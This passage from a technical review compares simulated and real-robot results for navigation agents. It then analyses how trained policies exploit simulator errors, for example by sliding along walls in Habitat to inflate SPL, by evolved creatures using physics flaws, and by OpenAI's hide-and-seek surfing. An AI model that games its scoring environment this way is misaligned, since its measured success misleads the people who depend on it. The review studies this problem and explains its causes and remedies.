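| Replica, scanner's photographs | 55.9% | |
| Replica, robot's own camera images | 49.5% | −6.4 |
| Replica, robot's images, agent retrained with random colour changes | 52.0% | +2.5 |
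| Robot, with a map and the navigation graph | 46.8% | −5.2 |
| Robot, with neither | 22.5% | −24.3 |

For the second condition, the team photographed Coda with the robot's camera from the same viewpoints and loaded these pictures into the simulator. Only the images changed, so this step isolates the effect of the cheaper camera, which lost detail in bright and dark areas. When the team repeated the test with pictures from three different days, success varied by about 2 points. Randomly changing the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the training images, a form of domain randomisation, recovered 2.5 of the 6.4 points.

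In the fourth condition the agent drove the robot. It had a pre-made laser map of the office and the simulator's graph, so it did not use the subgoal model. The robot completed all 111 runs without a collision and never failed to travel along an edge of the graph, although the office has five gaps only 80 to 90 cm wide between pieces of furniture. This supports the defenders of the graph, who argue that ordinary robot software can handle movement between viewpoints. Anderson and colleagues attribute the 5.2-point loss mainly to the robot stopping slightly away from the exact viewpoints, which changed what its camera saw. They add that people, who are very rare in the training images, sometimes walked through the office.

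That loss is also small enough to be partly luck, since the standard error is almost 5 points with 111 runs and a success rate near 50%. But the robot often reached the goal by a different route, which success rates don't measure. Anderson and colleagues scored how closely pairs of paths matched, with 1 for identical paths. The simulated agent's paths before and after colour retraining scored 0.70, while the robot's paths scored only 0.44 against those of the retrained agent in simulation.

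### What the last step combines

The last step accounts for 24.3 of the 33.4 points lost, or nearly three quarters. That step removed both the graph and the laser map. The robot had to rely on the subgoal model for the first time because it no longer had the graph. It also had to build a map from scratch on every run, while working out its own position, because it no longer had the laser map.

Anderson and colleagues mainly blame the subgoal model. It proposed waypoints that led down a spiral staircase and missed the narrow gaps between bookshelves. Across all 111 runs, the robot never travelled certain stretches of the office that it had covered when it had the graph. Collisions played a smaller part, since the robot hit only a table and a chair.

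The path lengths fit this explanation. The robot travelled 8.0 m on average without the map and graph, compared with 11.3 m with them. Without them, it came within 3 m of the goal at any point in only 26.1% of runs, so most failed runs never got near the goal. Poor stopping lowered its success rate by less than 4 percentage points.

Even so, the experiment cannot show how much of the 24-point drop came from each cause. That would require testing a robot with the laser map but without the graph, choosing among the subgoal model's proposals. If it succeeded about 45% of the time, the missing map would explain the drop, and if about 25%, the subgoal model would. Glass walls make the two causes harder to separate, because a laser may fail to detect them, which could cause errors in both the subgoal model's proposals and the map.

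Krantz and Lee's transfer experiment in simulation provides indirect support, since losing the graph's candidate positions reduced their agent's performance more than twice as much as realistic driving did. The ratio could differ on a robot, but losing the candidate positions would probably still have the larger effect.

The experiment also covered only one building, Coda, with one agent and one robot. The results describe that setup well, but they can't show whether a better agent would have lost fewer points, or whether an office with less glass would have been easier.

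### Agents that never had a graph

Anderson and colleagues suggested improving the subgoal model or removing it, for example by training agents to choose a heading and distance directly. VLN-CE made such training possible, and several teams have since run agents trained in it on robots.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Abeywansa, Dissanayake and colleagues, October 2026) tested an older agent, the cross-modal attention (CMA) agent that Krantz and colleagues had introduced with VLN-CE, on a robot that steers like a car. The agent's actions include turning on the spot, which such a robot can't do, so separate software adjusted speed and steering around obstacles. The team first drove the robot by joystick along 20 routes in six environments and used the recordings to retrain the network's last layer. They also brightened the camera images and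 corrected the depth images to look more like the simulator's.

In 18 runs across six indoor environments, the retrained agent had an SPL of 0.26, compared with 0.32 for the agent in simulation. Abeywansa and colleagues give no success rate, but SPL cannot exceed the success rate, so at least about a quarter of the runs succeeded. With 18 runs, a difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. The simulated score also comes from the VLN-CE buildings, not a replica of the test sites, and the team may have recorded its retraining data at some of those sites. The study shows that an old agent can work on an awkward robot after a little local training, but it provides almost no evidence about the size of the gap.

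The same design without local training did far worse. *NaVid* (2024), which introduced a video-based vision-language model that outputs short movement commands, tested four agents on a TurtleBot4 in a meeting room, an office, a laboratory and a lounge. All four had trained in continuous environments and issued low-level actions. Each agent received 25 simple and 25 complex instructions per room, or 200 in all. Simple instructions named one landmark to go to, and complex ones chained two to five such steps.

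| Agent | Simulated success, VLN-CE | Robot success, simple | Robot success, complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 25% | 1% | 0% |
| CMA | 32% | 3% | 0% |
| WS-MGMap | 39% | 51% | 22% |
| NaVid | 37% | 85% | 47% |

In simulation, 14 points separate the best and worst of these agents. On the robot, WS-MGMap finished most of the simple instructions, while Seq2Seq and CMA finished almost none. The researchers attribute these failures to differences in colour and depth between VLN-CE and the real rooms. Abeywansa and colleagues' agent also failed immediately on every route when they left out the image corrections. WS-MGMap builds a map of objects as it moves, which seems to have made it somewhat less sensitive to these differences.

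These results show that removing the graph is not enough to make an agent work on a robot. CMA never used a graph, and it still lost nearly all of its performance there.

### Larger models and easier instructions

NaVid's robot scores are higher than its simulated score, even though a robot run counted as a success only within 1.5 m of the goal and a simulated one within 3 m. The most likely reason is that the robot's instructions were easier. *Uni-NaVid* (2024) describes a successor trained on several navigation tasks and tested on a robot with 25 simple and 25 complex instructions. One simple instruction was "Turn left 5 steps, then stop." Both models did well on the simple set, and Uni-NaVid did clearly better on the complex one. Such tests show that a robot can carry out commands, but their results are not comparable with those on Room-to-Room's longer routes.

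The same caution applies to the experiments in *NaVILA* (2024). NaVILA is a vision-language model that outputs a command such as "move forward 75 cm", which a separate walking policy carries out. Running on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, it attempted 25 instructions three times each, in a workspace, a home and outdoors. It succeeded on every simple instruction. On complex ones it succeeded 80% of the time in the workspace, 67% in the home and 83% outdoors. In simulation, it succeeded on 54% of Room-to-Room routes in VLN-CE.

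A version of NaVILA trained without videos of people touring real places failed every outdoor run and succeeded on only 47% of the simple instructions in the home. It used the same walking policy and robot as the full version, so the difference came from the training data. The VLN-CE buildings include no outdoor scenes to learn from.

In 2025 and 2026, robot tests became more standardised, though they stayed small. *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (Wei et al., 2025) introduced DualVLN, in which a large vision-language model picks a target point in the image and a small, fast network plans a path towards it. Wei and colleagues tested DualVLN against CMA, NaVid, NaVILA and StreamVLN, another video-based model, in a hallway, a bedroom and an office, running each model 20 times in each place. DualVLN did best, and it also had the highest success rate of the five in VLN-CE, at 64.3%.

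He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, repeated this protocol on a Go2 in October 2026 with a stricter measure, counting a run as a success only if the robot reached the goal without touching anything. DualVLN succeeded in 80% of hallway runs, 55% of bedroom runs and 30% of runs from one room to another. VeSTA, a version of DualVLN that He and colleagues retrained to avoid contact, succeeded in 95%, 65% and 45%. In total, DualVLN succeeded in 33 of 60 runs and VeSTA in 41 of 60, a promising but not decisive difference. Success rates in simulation, under a rule that stops the robot when it hits something, were much closer, at 51.5% for DualVLN and 53.6% for VeSTA.

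Some robot results are only demonstrations. In *Enhancing Vision-Language Navigation with Multimodal Event Knowledge from Real-World Indoor Tour Videos* (2026), a wheeled robot finds a water dispenser in an office that researchers had mapped beforehand. One successful trip shows that the system can run on a robot, but not how often it would succeed.

### Longer tests in varied places

Wang and colleagues' tests are harder than most. JanusVLN lost 39 points between simulation and robot, and CLASH lost 15. JanusVLN outputs steps and turns from a single forward-facing camera. CLASH picks waypoints from a panorama, keeps its own graph of places it has seen, and drives with the help of a 3D laser scanner.

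Collisions explain much of the difference. JanusVLN collided in 51% of its runs and CLASH in 7%, and Wang and colleagues ended a run at the first collision. If all the runs with collisions counted as failures, JanusVLN succeeded in 22 of its 49 collision-free runs (45%) and CLASH in 51 of its 93 (55%). That 10-point difference is much closer to the 5-point difference in simulation, although the runs that ended in collisions may have been the hardest.

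CLASH had a wider view and a laser scanner as well as a graph it built for itself, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the test does not show that such a graph is better than no graph. All its collisions occurred in two of the ten places, where it ran into low steps beneath the laser's scanning plane. It also passed within 3 m of the goal in 67% of runs but stopped there in only 51%.

General-purpose AI models have now scored higher in simulation than specialised navigation agents. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave such models a single camera view and four actions, with no navigation training, map or list of waypoints. On 100 Room-to-Room episodes in continuous space, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 83% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 82%. The specialised agents compared in the previous section succeeded roughly 65% of the time. Robostral Navigate, the best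 specialised agent that Zhou and colleagues list, reached 77.4%, but on the full validation set. The study's one human tester reached 94%.

The graph's set of waypoints had also lost much of its value for these models. Small models did much better when they had to choose from proposed waypoints, with one rising from 5% to 43%, but the strongest models hardly changed. Opus 5.5 did somewhat better when waypoints were optional, at 85.7%, and a tool that builds a map from camera and depth images raised the best result to 88%.

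Zhou and colleagues then tried agents on a Go2 robot in 31 exploratory episodes at two indoor sites. The agents had trouble judging what the robot's body could do and whether a command had worked. The simulator rarely exposes either weakness because its simulated body is simple and its steps are exact. The trials were too few and too informal to give a success rate that could be compared with the 83%.

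### Testing in replicas again

Almost none of these studies can separate the effect of moving to a robot from the effect of moving to a new building with new instructions. Yu, Long and colleagues (2026) came closest in *One Scan is Enough*. They scanned an office, a cottage, a teaching building and two apartments with an iPhone and turned the scans into replicas by Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from photographs as many small coloured blobs. They tested each method 500 times in the replicas and 200 times on a robot, using the same kinds of task. Success in both settings required stopping within 1.5 m of the goal. A language model wrote the instructions from rendered images, and people checked the ones used for evaluation.

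Among existing models, NaVILA succeeded in 20% of tests both in the replicas and on the robot. Uni-NaVid scored 22% and 20%, StreamVLN 23% and 18%, and OmniNav, which has a 69.5% success rate in VLN-CE, 23% and 22%. The simulation-to-real gap for these agents was at most 5 percentage points. The drop from the VLN-CE benchmark to the replicas was much larger. The replicas differ from the benchmark in their buildings, images and camera, and they have a stricter distance limit and instructions that sometimes name only an object or a need and give no route.

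Success rates on robots also depend heavily on the test. NaVILA succeeded on 67% to 100% of runs in its developers' trials and on 20% in this comparison.

A small gap means little when success is this low, because an agent that usually fails in simulation cannot do much worse on a robot. Yu and colleagues' own model, RealNav, is a better example of a small gap. After basic training on VLN-CE data, it scored 23% in the replicas and 25% on the robot. They then trained it further inside each building's replica, with automatically generated routes and instructions, and it scored 85% in both. Training it on 20 human-driven routes per building instead gave 44% in the replicas and 49% on the robot.

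The main doubt about the 85% is that the training and test routes in a building could overlap. To check for memorisation, the team ran 100 more robot trials in unscanned parts of the same buildings. The adapted model succeeded in 82% of them, and the version trained on human-driven routes in 41%. This makes simple memorisation of routes an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the model would do as well in a new building, because the unscanned areas presumably shared furniture and style with the scanned ones.

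### Has dropping the graph closed the gap?

The table lists results with both a robot and a simulated success rate. Only the replica rows compare the same places. In the others, the simulated score comes from a benchmark with different buildings and instructions.

| Agent | Source | Robot runs | Places | Robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop, map and graph | Anderson and colleagues | 111 | 1 office | 46.8% | 55.9% (replica) |
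| EnvDrop, neither | Anderson and colleagues | 111 | 1 office | 22.5% | 55.9% (replica) |
| NaVid | *NaVid* | 200 | 4 rooms | 66% | 37% |
| NaVILA | *NaVILA* | 75 | 3 kinds of place | 67–100% | 54% |
| JanusVLN | Wang and colleagues | 100 | 10 places | 22% | 61% |
| CLASH | Wang and colleagues | 100 | 10 places | 51% | 66% |
| DualVLN, no contact allowed on robot | He and colleagues | 60 | 3 indoor scenes | 55% | 51.5% |
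| VeSTA, no contact allowed on robot | He and colleagues | 60 | 3 indoor scenes | 68% | 53.6% |
| NaVILA | Yu and colleagues | 200 | 5 buildings | 20% | 20% (replicas) |
| RealNav, adapted to each building | Yu and colleagues | 200 | 5 buildings | 85% | 85% (replicas) |

Without a graph, an agent outputs its own movements and does not need another model to reproduce the graph's viewpoints, a step that was probably the largest source of loss in Coda. But CMA and JanusVLN had no graph, and both still did far worse on a robot than in simulation. Their problems were unfamiliar images and obstacles that they did not see or remember.

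In the one case where an agent did well both in simulation and on a robot, it had trained in a copy of the building where it would work. The same training could help a graph agent too. In Coda, the graph agent came much closer to its simulated score when the team gave it advance information about the building.

Only two of the eleven robot studies discussed in this section built replicas of their test sites, and only Anderson and colleagues ran exactly the same instructions in the replica and at the real site. Doing so in 2020 required a specialised camera and a hand-built graph. Yu and colleagues scanned all five of their buildings, 768 m² in total, with a phone in 62 minutes, then aligned each map by hand once.

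## How agents learn to exploit errors in simulated collisions

Several agents in these robot tests did badly because they ran into things. JanusVLN, for example, collided in about half of its runs. A collision can end a run on a real robot but carries almost no penalty in many simulators, so training there does little to teach an agent to avoid walls. More generally, agents trained in simulation tend to learn to exploit any simulator error that helps them, and collisions are the best-studied example.

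### Why training favours overrated policies

Training searches through a very large number of policies for one with a high simulated score. That score has two parts:

simulated score(π) = real score(π) + error(π)

Training maximizes the simulated score without distinguishing real performance from simulator error. Suppose policy A keeps clear of walls and succeeds on 70% of trips on a robot and 72% in simulation. Policy B scrapes along walls to save time and succeeds on 50% of trips on the robot and 85% in simulation. Training will select B, which raises the simulated success rate by 13 points but lowers the real one by 20. The simulator may be accurate for most policies, but this can happen if the search finds even one that it badly overrates.

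Errors don't even have to lean in any direction for this to happen. Imagine 100 policies that all succeed 60% of the time in reality, and a simulator whose score for each is off by a random amount, typically 5 points either way. The best-looking of the 100 will score about 72% on average. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. They study simulators whose physical parameters, such as masses and friction, are uncertain, and train on n settings drawn at random. They show that

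E[max over π of the average score on n settings] ≥ max over π of the true expected score

where E is the average over possible draws. The best simulated score is therefore too optimistic on average, and the bias shrinks as n grows. This is an argument for domain randomisation, but it only covers errors that vary from one setting to the next. If every simulated setting has the same wrong rule for collisions, drawing more of them doesn't help.

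### How much damage a small error can do

A result called the simulation lemma puts a limit on the damage. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, and it compares the value of one fixed policy in two worlds, such as a simulator and reality. Value means the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount γ is a number just below 1, so later rewards count for less. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard form:

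|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

V and V̂ are the policy's values in the two worlds, and ε_R is the largest error in a single step's reward. ε_T is the largest total error in the probabilities of a step's possible next states. If the simulator sends the agent to the wrong place 1% of the time, ε_T is 0.02, because the wrong places get 1% too much probability and the right ones 1% too little.

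Take γ = 0.99, correct rewards and that 1% error. The largest possible value is 100, and the standard lemma allows the two values to differ by 99, which rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr show that this is too pessimistic, because the usual proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Their corrected bound is

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

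and it gives 49.75, or about half the whole range.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no general bound can be lower. In one world, the agent stays in a good state forever and earns 1 at each step. In the other, it has a 1% chance at each step of dropping into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. A discount of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance per step that the episode ends, so the trap roughly doubles the chance that rewards stop at each step and roughly halves the value.

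The guarantee is even weaker for trained policies. Lobel and Parr show that if training finds the best policy for the simulator, that policy can fall short of the best policy for the real world by up to twice the bound. Here, twice the bound is 99.5 out of 100.

Robots rarely do as badly as the worst case, which requires an error at every step, always in the same direction, with no chance to recover. A 2 cm wheel slip usually puts the robot 2 cm out of position, and the policy can correct for it when the next camera image arrives. In the proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), the difference in value is a discounted sum of one-step errors along the path the policy takes, so errors in states it never visits don't count.

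The same fact explains why a simulator can pass every accuracy test and still be unsuitable for training, since training changes the path the agent takes. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma for simulators learned from recordings. Its bound has one term for the simulator's error on the recorded behaviour and another for how far the new policy departs from that behaviour.

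*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an extreme example of such a departure. The study trained policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, inside neural networks that had learned to predict its motion. The networks were accurate on recordings not used in their training, but none of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. In the learned simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, but in a physics engine the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. Their simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times farther from the recorded data than those of the policy that the robot model's developers had trained.

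### The sliding rule

In navigation simulators the error that has received most attention is sliding. Habitat keeps a map of the floor, called a navigation mesh, that marks every place where the agent's body fits. When the policy outputs "move forward", the simulator

- works out the point 0.25 m ahead,
- moves the agent there if the whole step stays on the mesh, and
- otherwise, with sliding on, shifts the end point back to the mesh, so that the agent ends up farther along the wall.

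With sliding off, the agent stays at or near the place where it hit the wall. Turns work the same way in both settings.

*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) traces the rule to video games, where it makes control smoother for human players. It was also on by default in several other research simulators, including AI2-THOR and the first version of Gibson's simulator. A LoCoBot's bump sensors stop it on contact.

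The original Habitat reward, 1 point per metre of progress minus 0.01 per step, helps explain why training would not discourage contact. Suppose an agent's route runs along a long wall, but the agent is heading into the wall at an angle of 10 degrees. If it slides, a 0.25 m forward step moves it 0.25 × cos 10° = 0.246 m along the wall, so it loses only 4 mm of progress. Turning 10 degrees to line up with the wall takes one step, and the penalty for that step equals the reward for 1 cm of progress. The turn therefore increases the total reward only if the wall continues for at least three more steps. A robot that stops on contact would lose the rest of the forward step and still be facing the wall.

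Sliding also distorted SPL, because Habitat recorded each slide as a straight line. If an agent slid 0.12 m along one wall and 0.09 m along the next, round a right-angled corner, it would travel 0.21 m, but Habitat would record only 0.15 m, the length of the straight line through the corner. Kadian and colleagues found trained agents doing this and called it cheating, though the agents had no notion of breaking a rule and had simply learned movements that the simulator allowed and scored well.

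### Nine agents, one room and its replica

Kadian and colleagues came across sliding while asking whether an agent that beats another in simulation would also beat it on a robot. They trained nine point-goal agents on 72 Gibson buildings for 500 million steps each. Three used a depth camera, three used a colour camera, and three estimated depth from colour images. In each group, one agent trained with sliding on and exact movement, and the other two trained with sliding off and random movement errors, one at half strength and one at full strength. The errors followed a model that other researchers had fitted to motion-capture recordings of the robot.

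The test room, which the team named CODA, measured 6.5 by 10 m, and none of the agents had trained in it. It is different from the office called CODA where Anderson and colleagues tested their instruction-following agent. The team arranged tall cardboard boxes in three layouts of increasing difficulty and scanned each one in about ten minutes. In every layout, each agent made each of five trips between marked points three times. Including the same trips in the replica, there were 810 runs. A run failed after 200 steps or 40 collisions.

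To compare the two sets of scores, the team defined a sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. It is an ordinary Pearson correlation across agents. If agent i scores s_i in the simulator and r_i on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages, then

SRCC = Σ(s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √(Σ(s_i − s̄)² × Σ(r_i − r̄)²)

Under the settings of the 2019 competition, with sliding on, the coefficient was 0.603 for SPL and 0.18 for success. In 9 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents, the agent with the higher SPL in the replica had the lower SPL on the robot. The coefficient for success was very low because all but one of the agents succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, so their success rates barely differed in simulation but differed widely on the robot.

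### Tuning the simulator

The team then kept the agents fixed and tested them in 22 simulator settings, with sliding on or off at each of 11 levels of movement error. The best setting had sliding off and no movement error.

| Measure | Competition settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

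Exact movement came out best, which is odd because no robot moves exactly. Kadian and colleagues suspect that the model of movement errors they borrowed did not match conditions in their room.

The main weakness is that the team chose the setting and scored it on the same nine agents in the same room. Picking the best of 22 settings by their correlation is itself an optimisation, so the result can be overrated just as policies can, and 0.844 is probably somewhat too high. With only nine agents, a measured correlation of 0.844 is compatible, by the usual formula, with a true one anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. The result also depended on an accurate replica, since deleting 5% of the triangles in its surface model lowered the coefficient by 23%. Later predictivity studies have used other robots and buildings.

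Still, there was a physical reason to switch sliding off, apart from the search. Doing so also improved the correlation among the six agents that had never trained with sliding. Their published SPL figures in the replica correlate with the robot's at about 0.61 with sliding on and 0.92 with it off. Sliding had evidently been hiding ordinary clumsiness as well as learned shortcuts, since it lets any agent that bumps into a box keep moving.

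### Did training with sliding hurt on the robot?

Kadian and colleagues wrote that policies relying on sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their results are less clear. The table gives average SPL for the three agents trained under each condition.

| Training condition | Robot | Replica, sliding on | Replica, sliding off | Gibson, sliding on | Gibson, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
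| Sliding on, exact movement | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Sliding off, half-strength errors | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Sliding off, full-strength errors | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The results from Gibson's simulated furnished buildings fit the claim that agents learn to exploit errors in simulated collisions. Agents trained with sliding lost 44% of their SPL (success weighted by path length) when the simulator stopped allowing it. Agents trained without sliding also lost some, but they still scored clearly higher when sliding was off.

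On the robot, however, the agents trained with sliding averaged 0.61 and the other six 0.55. The whole advantage comes from the colour-camera agents, among which the one trained with sliding scored 0.61 and the other two 0.33 and 0.44. Among the agents that used measured or estimated depth, those trained with sliding averaged 0.61 and the rest 0.63.

The robot runs do not show that sliding is harmless in training, because the agents also differed in movement errors. No agent trained with sliding off and exact movement, which would have separated the two effects, and there was only one agent for each combination of sensor and training condition. The room was also easier than a furnished flat, with a few large boxes that a camera could easily see instead of chair legs and doorways. It is reasonable to conclude that testing with sliding on gives misleading scores, and that training with it on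 probably hurts performance in cluttered spaces, though the robot runs did not show this.

Sliding alone does not make an agent navigate well, either. The team wrote a program that had a full map, walked straight at the goal and followed any wall it met in the shorter direction without ever getting stuck. Its SPL on the Gibson buildings was 0.46, against 0.59 for a depth agent tested with sliding off. On routes longer than 10 m, the scores were 0.05 and 0.23.

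### What later work found about sliding

The 2020 Habitat competition turned off sliding for both point-goal and object-goal navigation. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021), in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, also turned it off in a replica of the same laboratory room. Pandemic restrictions kept their experiments in simulation.

Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues (2021), in *Out of the Box*, tested their agent on a LoCoBot robot in an office with desks, chairs and doorways. When trained in simulation with sliding on, the agent tended to hit obstacles instead of avoiding them, and they report that agents trained this way get stuck when they try to slide in the real world. They changed the simulator so that an agent that had bumped into something could not go forward until it turned. In 50 real runs, the retrained agent reached the goal 60% of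 the time. It still touched something in about 60% of the runs, and in 14% it got stuck or ran out of steps. They did not run the old agent for comparison, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, studied a task in which an agent sees a photograph and must go to where it was taken. A recent agent with a small, simple vision network had seemed to nearly match DEBiT, a much larger agent whose vision network was first trained to judge the relative position of two images. With sliding on in both training and testing, the small agent succeeded 83.6% of the time and DEBiT 90.5%. With sliding off in both, the small agent fell to 31.7% and DEBiT to 81.7%, widening the gap from 7 points to 50.

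Their next experiment complicates the advice to train without sliding. These are success rates in simulated tests with sliding off:

| Training | Small agent | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding off | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Sliding on | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Sliding on, then further training with it off | 65.7% | 79.6% |

DEBiT did worse when trained with sliding on, but the small agent did much better if it had first trained that way. Most of both agents' failures came from running out of time, often far from the goal and after getting stuck. Monaci and colleagues suggest that without sliding the small agent got stuck so often that it rarely saw the last few metres of a route, and so never learned to compare its view with the photograph. Something similar may explain why Kadian's colour-camera agent did better on the robot after training with sliding, since judging distances from colour images is also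 hard to learn. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Habitat still has sliding on by default, and some new simulators also include it. *Image2Sim* (2026) describes a navigation simulator that rejects a step into an obstacle and instead slides the agent along the obstacle's edge. The paper calls this physically plausible.

The sliding setting matters a great deal for instruction-following agents. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) ran six published agents on all 1,839 unseen validation episodes of R2R-CE, with sliding on and then off. They also tested a small add-on that records the agent's position and heading when a forward step fails and blocks the agent from repeating that step. It also blocks steps where the depth images show an obstacle. In both cases it turns the agent to a clear heading, moves it one step and returns control.

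| Agent | Sliding on | Sliding off | Sliding off, with add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 60.7% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 57.4% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 52.2% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 50.1% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 24.7% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | not tested |

With sliding on, between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful runs included at least one collision. Turning sliding off also moves OmniNav from first place to third in the ranking. Only three of the papers with standard VLN-CE results that Pham and colleagues surveyed state whether sliding was on. The success rates of around 65% that recent papers report on R2R-CE are therefore hard to interpret for anyone who wants to put such an agent on a robot.

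The losses for ETPNav and ETP-R1 are probably overstated, though, because Pham and colleagues disabled ETPNav's rule of trying other headings after a failed step in order to treat all the agents alike. Without that rule, ETP-R1 succeeded in only 24.9% of RxR-CE episodes with sliding off, while its LCGNav version succeeded in 59.8% under the benchmark's usual no-sliding rule.

The add-on's results show that in most of the lost episodes, the agents walked into something and kept trying to walk forward. With sliding off, they got stuck in 43% to 71% of episodes, compared with 4% to 6% with sliding on. For ETP-R1, the memory of failed steps alone was enough to produce the whole gain in success. That is encouraging because a robot can detect a failed step from its own motion sensors. However, memory alone did not increase the share of runs that succeeded without touching anything. Adding the depth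 check raised that share from 29% to 39%. Pham and colleagues have not tested the add-on on a robot, where errors in tracking position could make failed steps harder to recognise.

### Exploits of other simulated physics

Programs that search for good behaviour were exploiting simulators long before Habitat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from researchers who evolved virtual creatures by keeping and varying the ones that scored best. When Karl Sims evolved swimmers, some scored well by exploiting flaws in the simulated physics, and he had to fix the flaws to get realistic swimming. In another project, the simulator took larger time steps for smaller creatures. Evolution produced creatures of only a few cells, which could gain from the errors these large steps caused. Kadian and colleagues mention a reinforcement learning case in which agents that OpenAI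 trained to play hide-and-seek learned to "surf" on top of obstacles.

A recent case involves water. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a policy for a soft robotic fish with one motor, which bends its tail from side to side. Their simulator does not model the swirling wake that a real tail leaves behind. It computes thrust from the tail's speed at that instant:

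v = A × 2πf, and thrust is proportional to v²

In the simulator, halving the stroke size A and doubling the number of strokes per second f leaves the thrust unchanged, so a tiny, rapid flutter produces as much thrust as a broad, slow stroke. When the policy controlled the motor directly, it settled on the flutter. Limiting motor speed didn't help, because the policy made the strokes smaller and faster until it reached the same tail speed. Smoothing the motor commands raised the frequency further.

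Maloney and colleagues prevented the flutter by limiting the movements available to the policy. The policy set the size, shape and frequency of a rhythmic stroke, with the frequency capped to match the range in which they had measured the real fish to fit the simulator. The resulting policy ran on the fish in an outdoor pool with no further training, and came within 5 cm of 11 out of 22 stationary targets. They never ran the fluttering policy on the fish, so its failure there is expected but untested. The approach is still useful because a simulator has to be accurate only for the movements the policy can make, and limiting those movements can be easier than improving the physics.

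Errors in simulated contact can also count against a policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks in which robot arms handle objects. In one episode, a policy placed a can in a basket and let go, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s within a single 4-millisecond step. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The physics engine, PhysX, had detected an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall when the two were not touching, and had pushed them apart at once.

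On five tasks of this kind, 40 of the 44 failures of a policy called LingBot-VA included such an event. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. After the team changed the PhysX threshold that caused the false contacts, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. A policy trained with reinforcement learning would not learn to trigger this kind of error, because it lowers the score. But the policy could still learn to avoid thin-walled baskets, or to put things into them in an odd way that a real basket doesn't require.

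## Simple motion models compared with full robot physics

Turning sliding off removes one error, but the simulated robot still has no weight, legs or motors. Several simulators now add these. The two most thorough studies of whether this helps navigation agents appear to disagree. One found that policies trained with simple motion did better on a physical robot than policies trained with detailed physics. The other found that agents trained without a simulated walking robot did badly when they had to steer one.

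### What each model computes

A kinematic model updates the robot's position directly. If the policy commands a forward velocity v and a turning rate ω for a time Δt, the new position and heading are

x′ = x + v cos θ × Δt, y′ = y + v sin θ × Δt, θ′ = θ + ω × Δt

The simulator checks whether the robot's body would overlap an obstacle at the new position, then renders the next image. Habitat's fixed 0.25 m forward step works the same way. The robot moves exactly as commanded, it never slips or falls, and its camera never shakes.

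A physics-based model computes motion from forces. For a legged robot, a walking controller turns the velocity command into a torque for each leg joint. The physics engine then computes the contact forces under the feet and the acceleration of each body part, advances the simulation by a few milliseconds, and the loop repeats. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) ran this loop 240 times a second beneath a policy that chose a new velocity once a second. Each decision therefore took 240 rounds of physics, compared with one update in the kinematic model. On the same hardware, they ran 500 million training steps in three days with the kinematic model and 50 million in seven days with physics, so the kinematic model completed about 23 times as many steps per day.

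There is a middle way. Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*, added to Habitat a small model of how their wheeled robot responds to a command. The policy picks a target speed v* three times a second. Between decisions, the model runs ten short updates of the robot's acceleration a and speed v, each covering Δ = 1/30 of a second:

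a(τ+1) = a(τ) + Δ × [f² × (v* − v(τ)) − 2ζf × a(τ)], then v(τ+1) = v(τ) + Δ × a(τ+1)

The constant f sets how quickly the robot responds, and ζ sets how strongly the response is damped. The turning rate follows a similar pair of equations. Bono and colleagues estimated the constants from recordings of the real robot, so the model covers the motors and the onboard controller together, and they did not need to know how the controller works.

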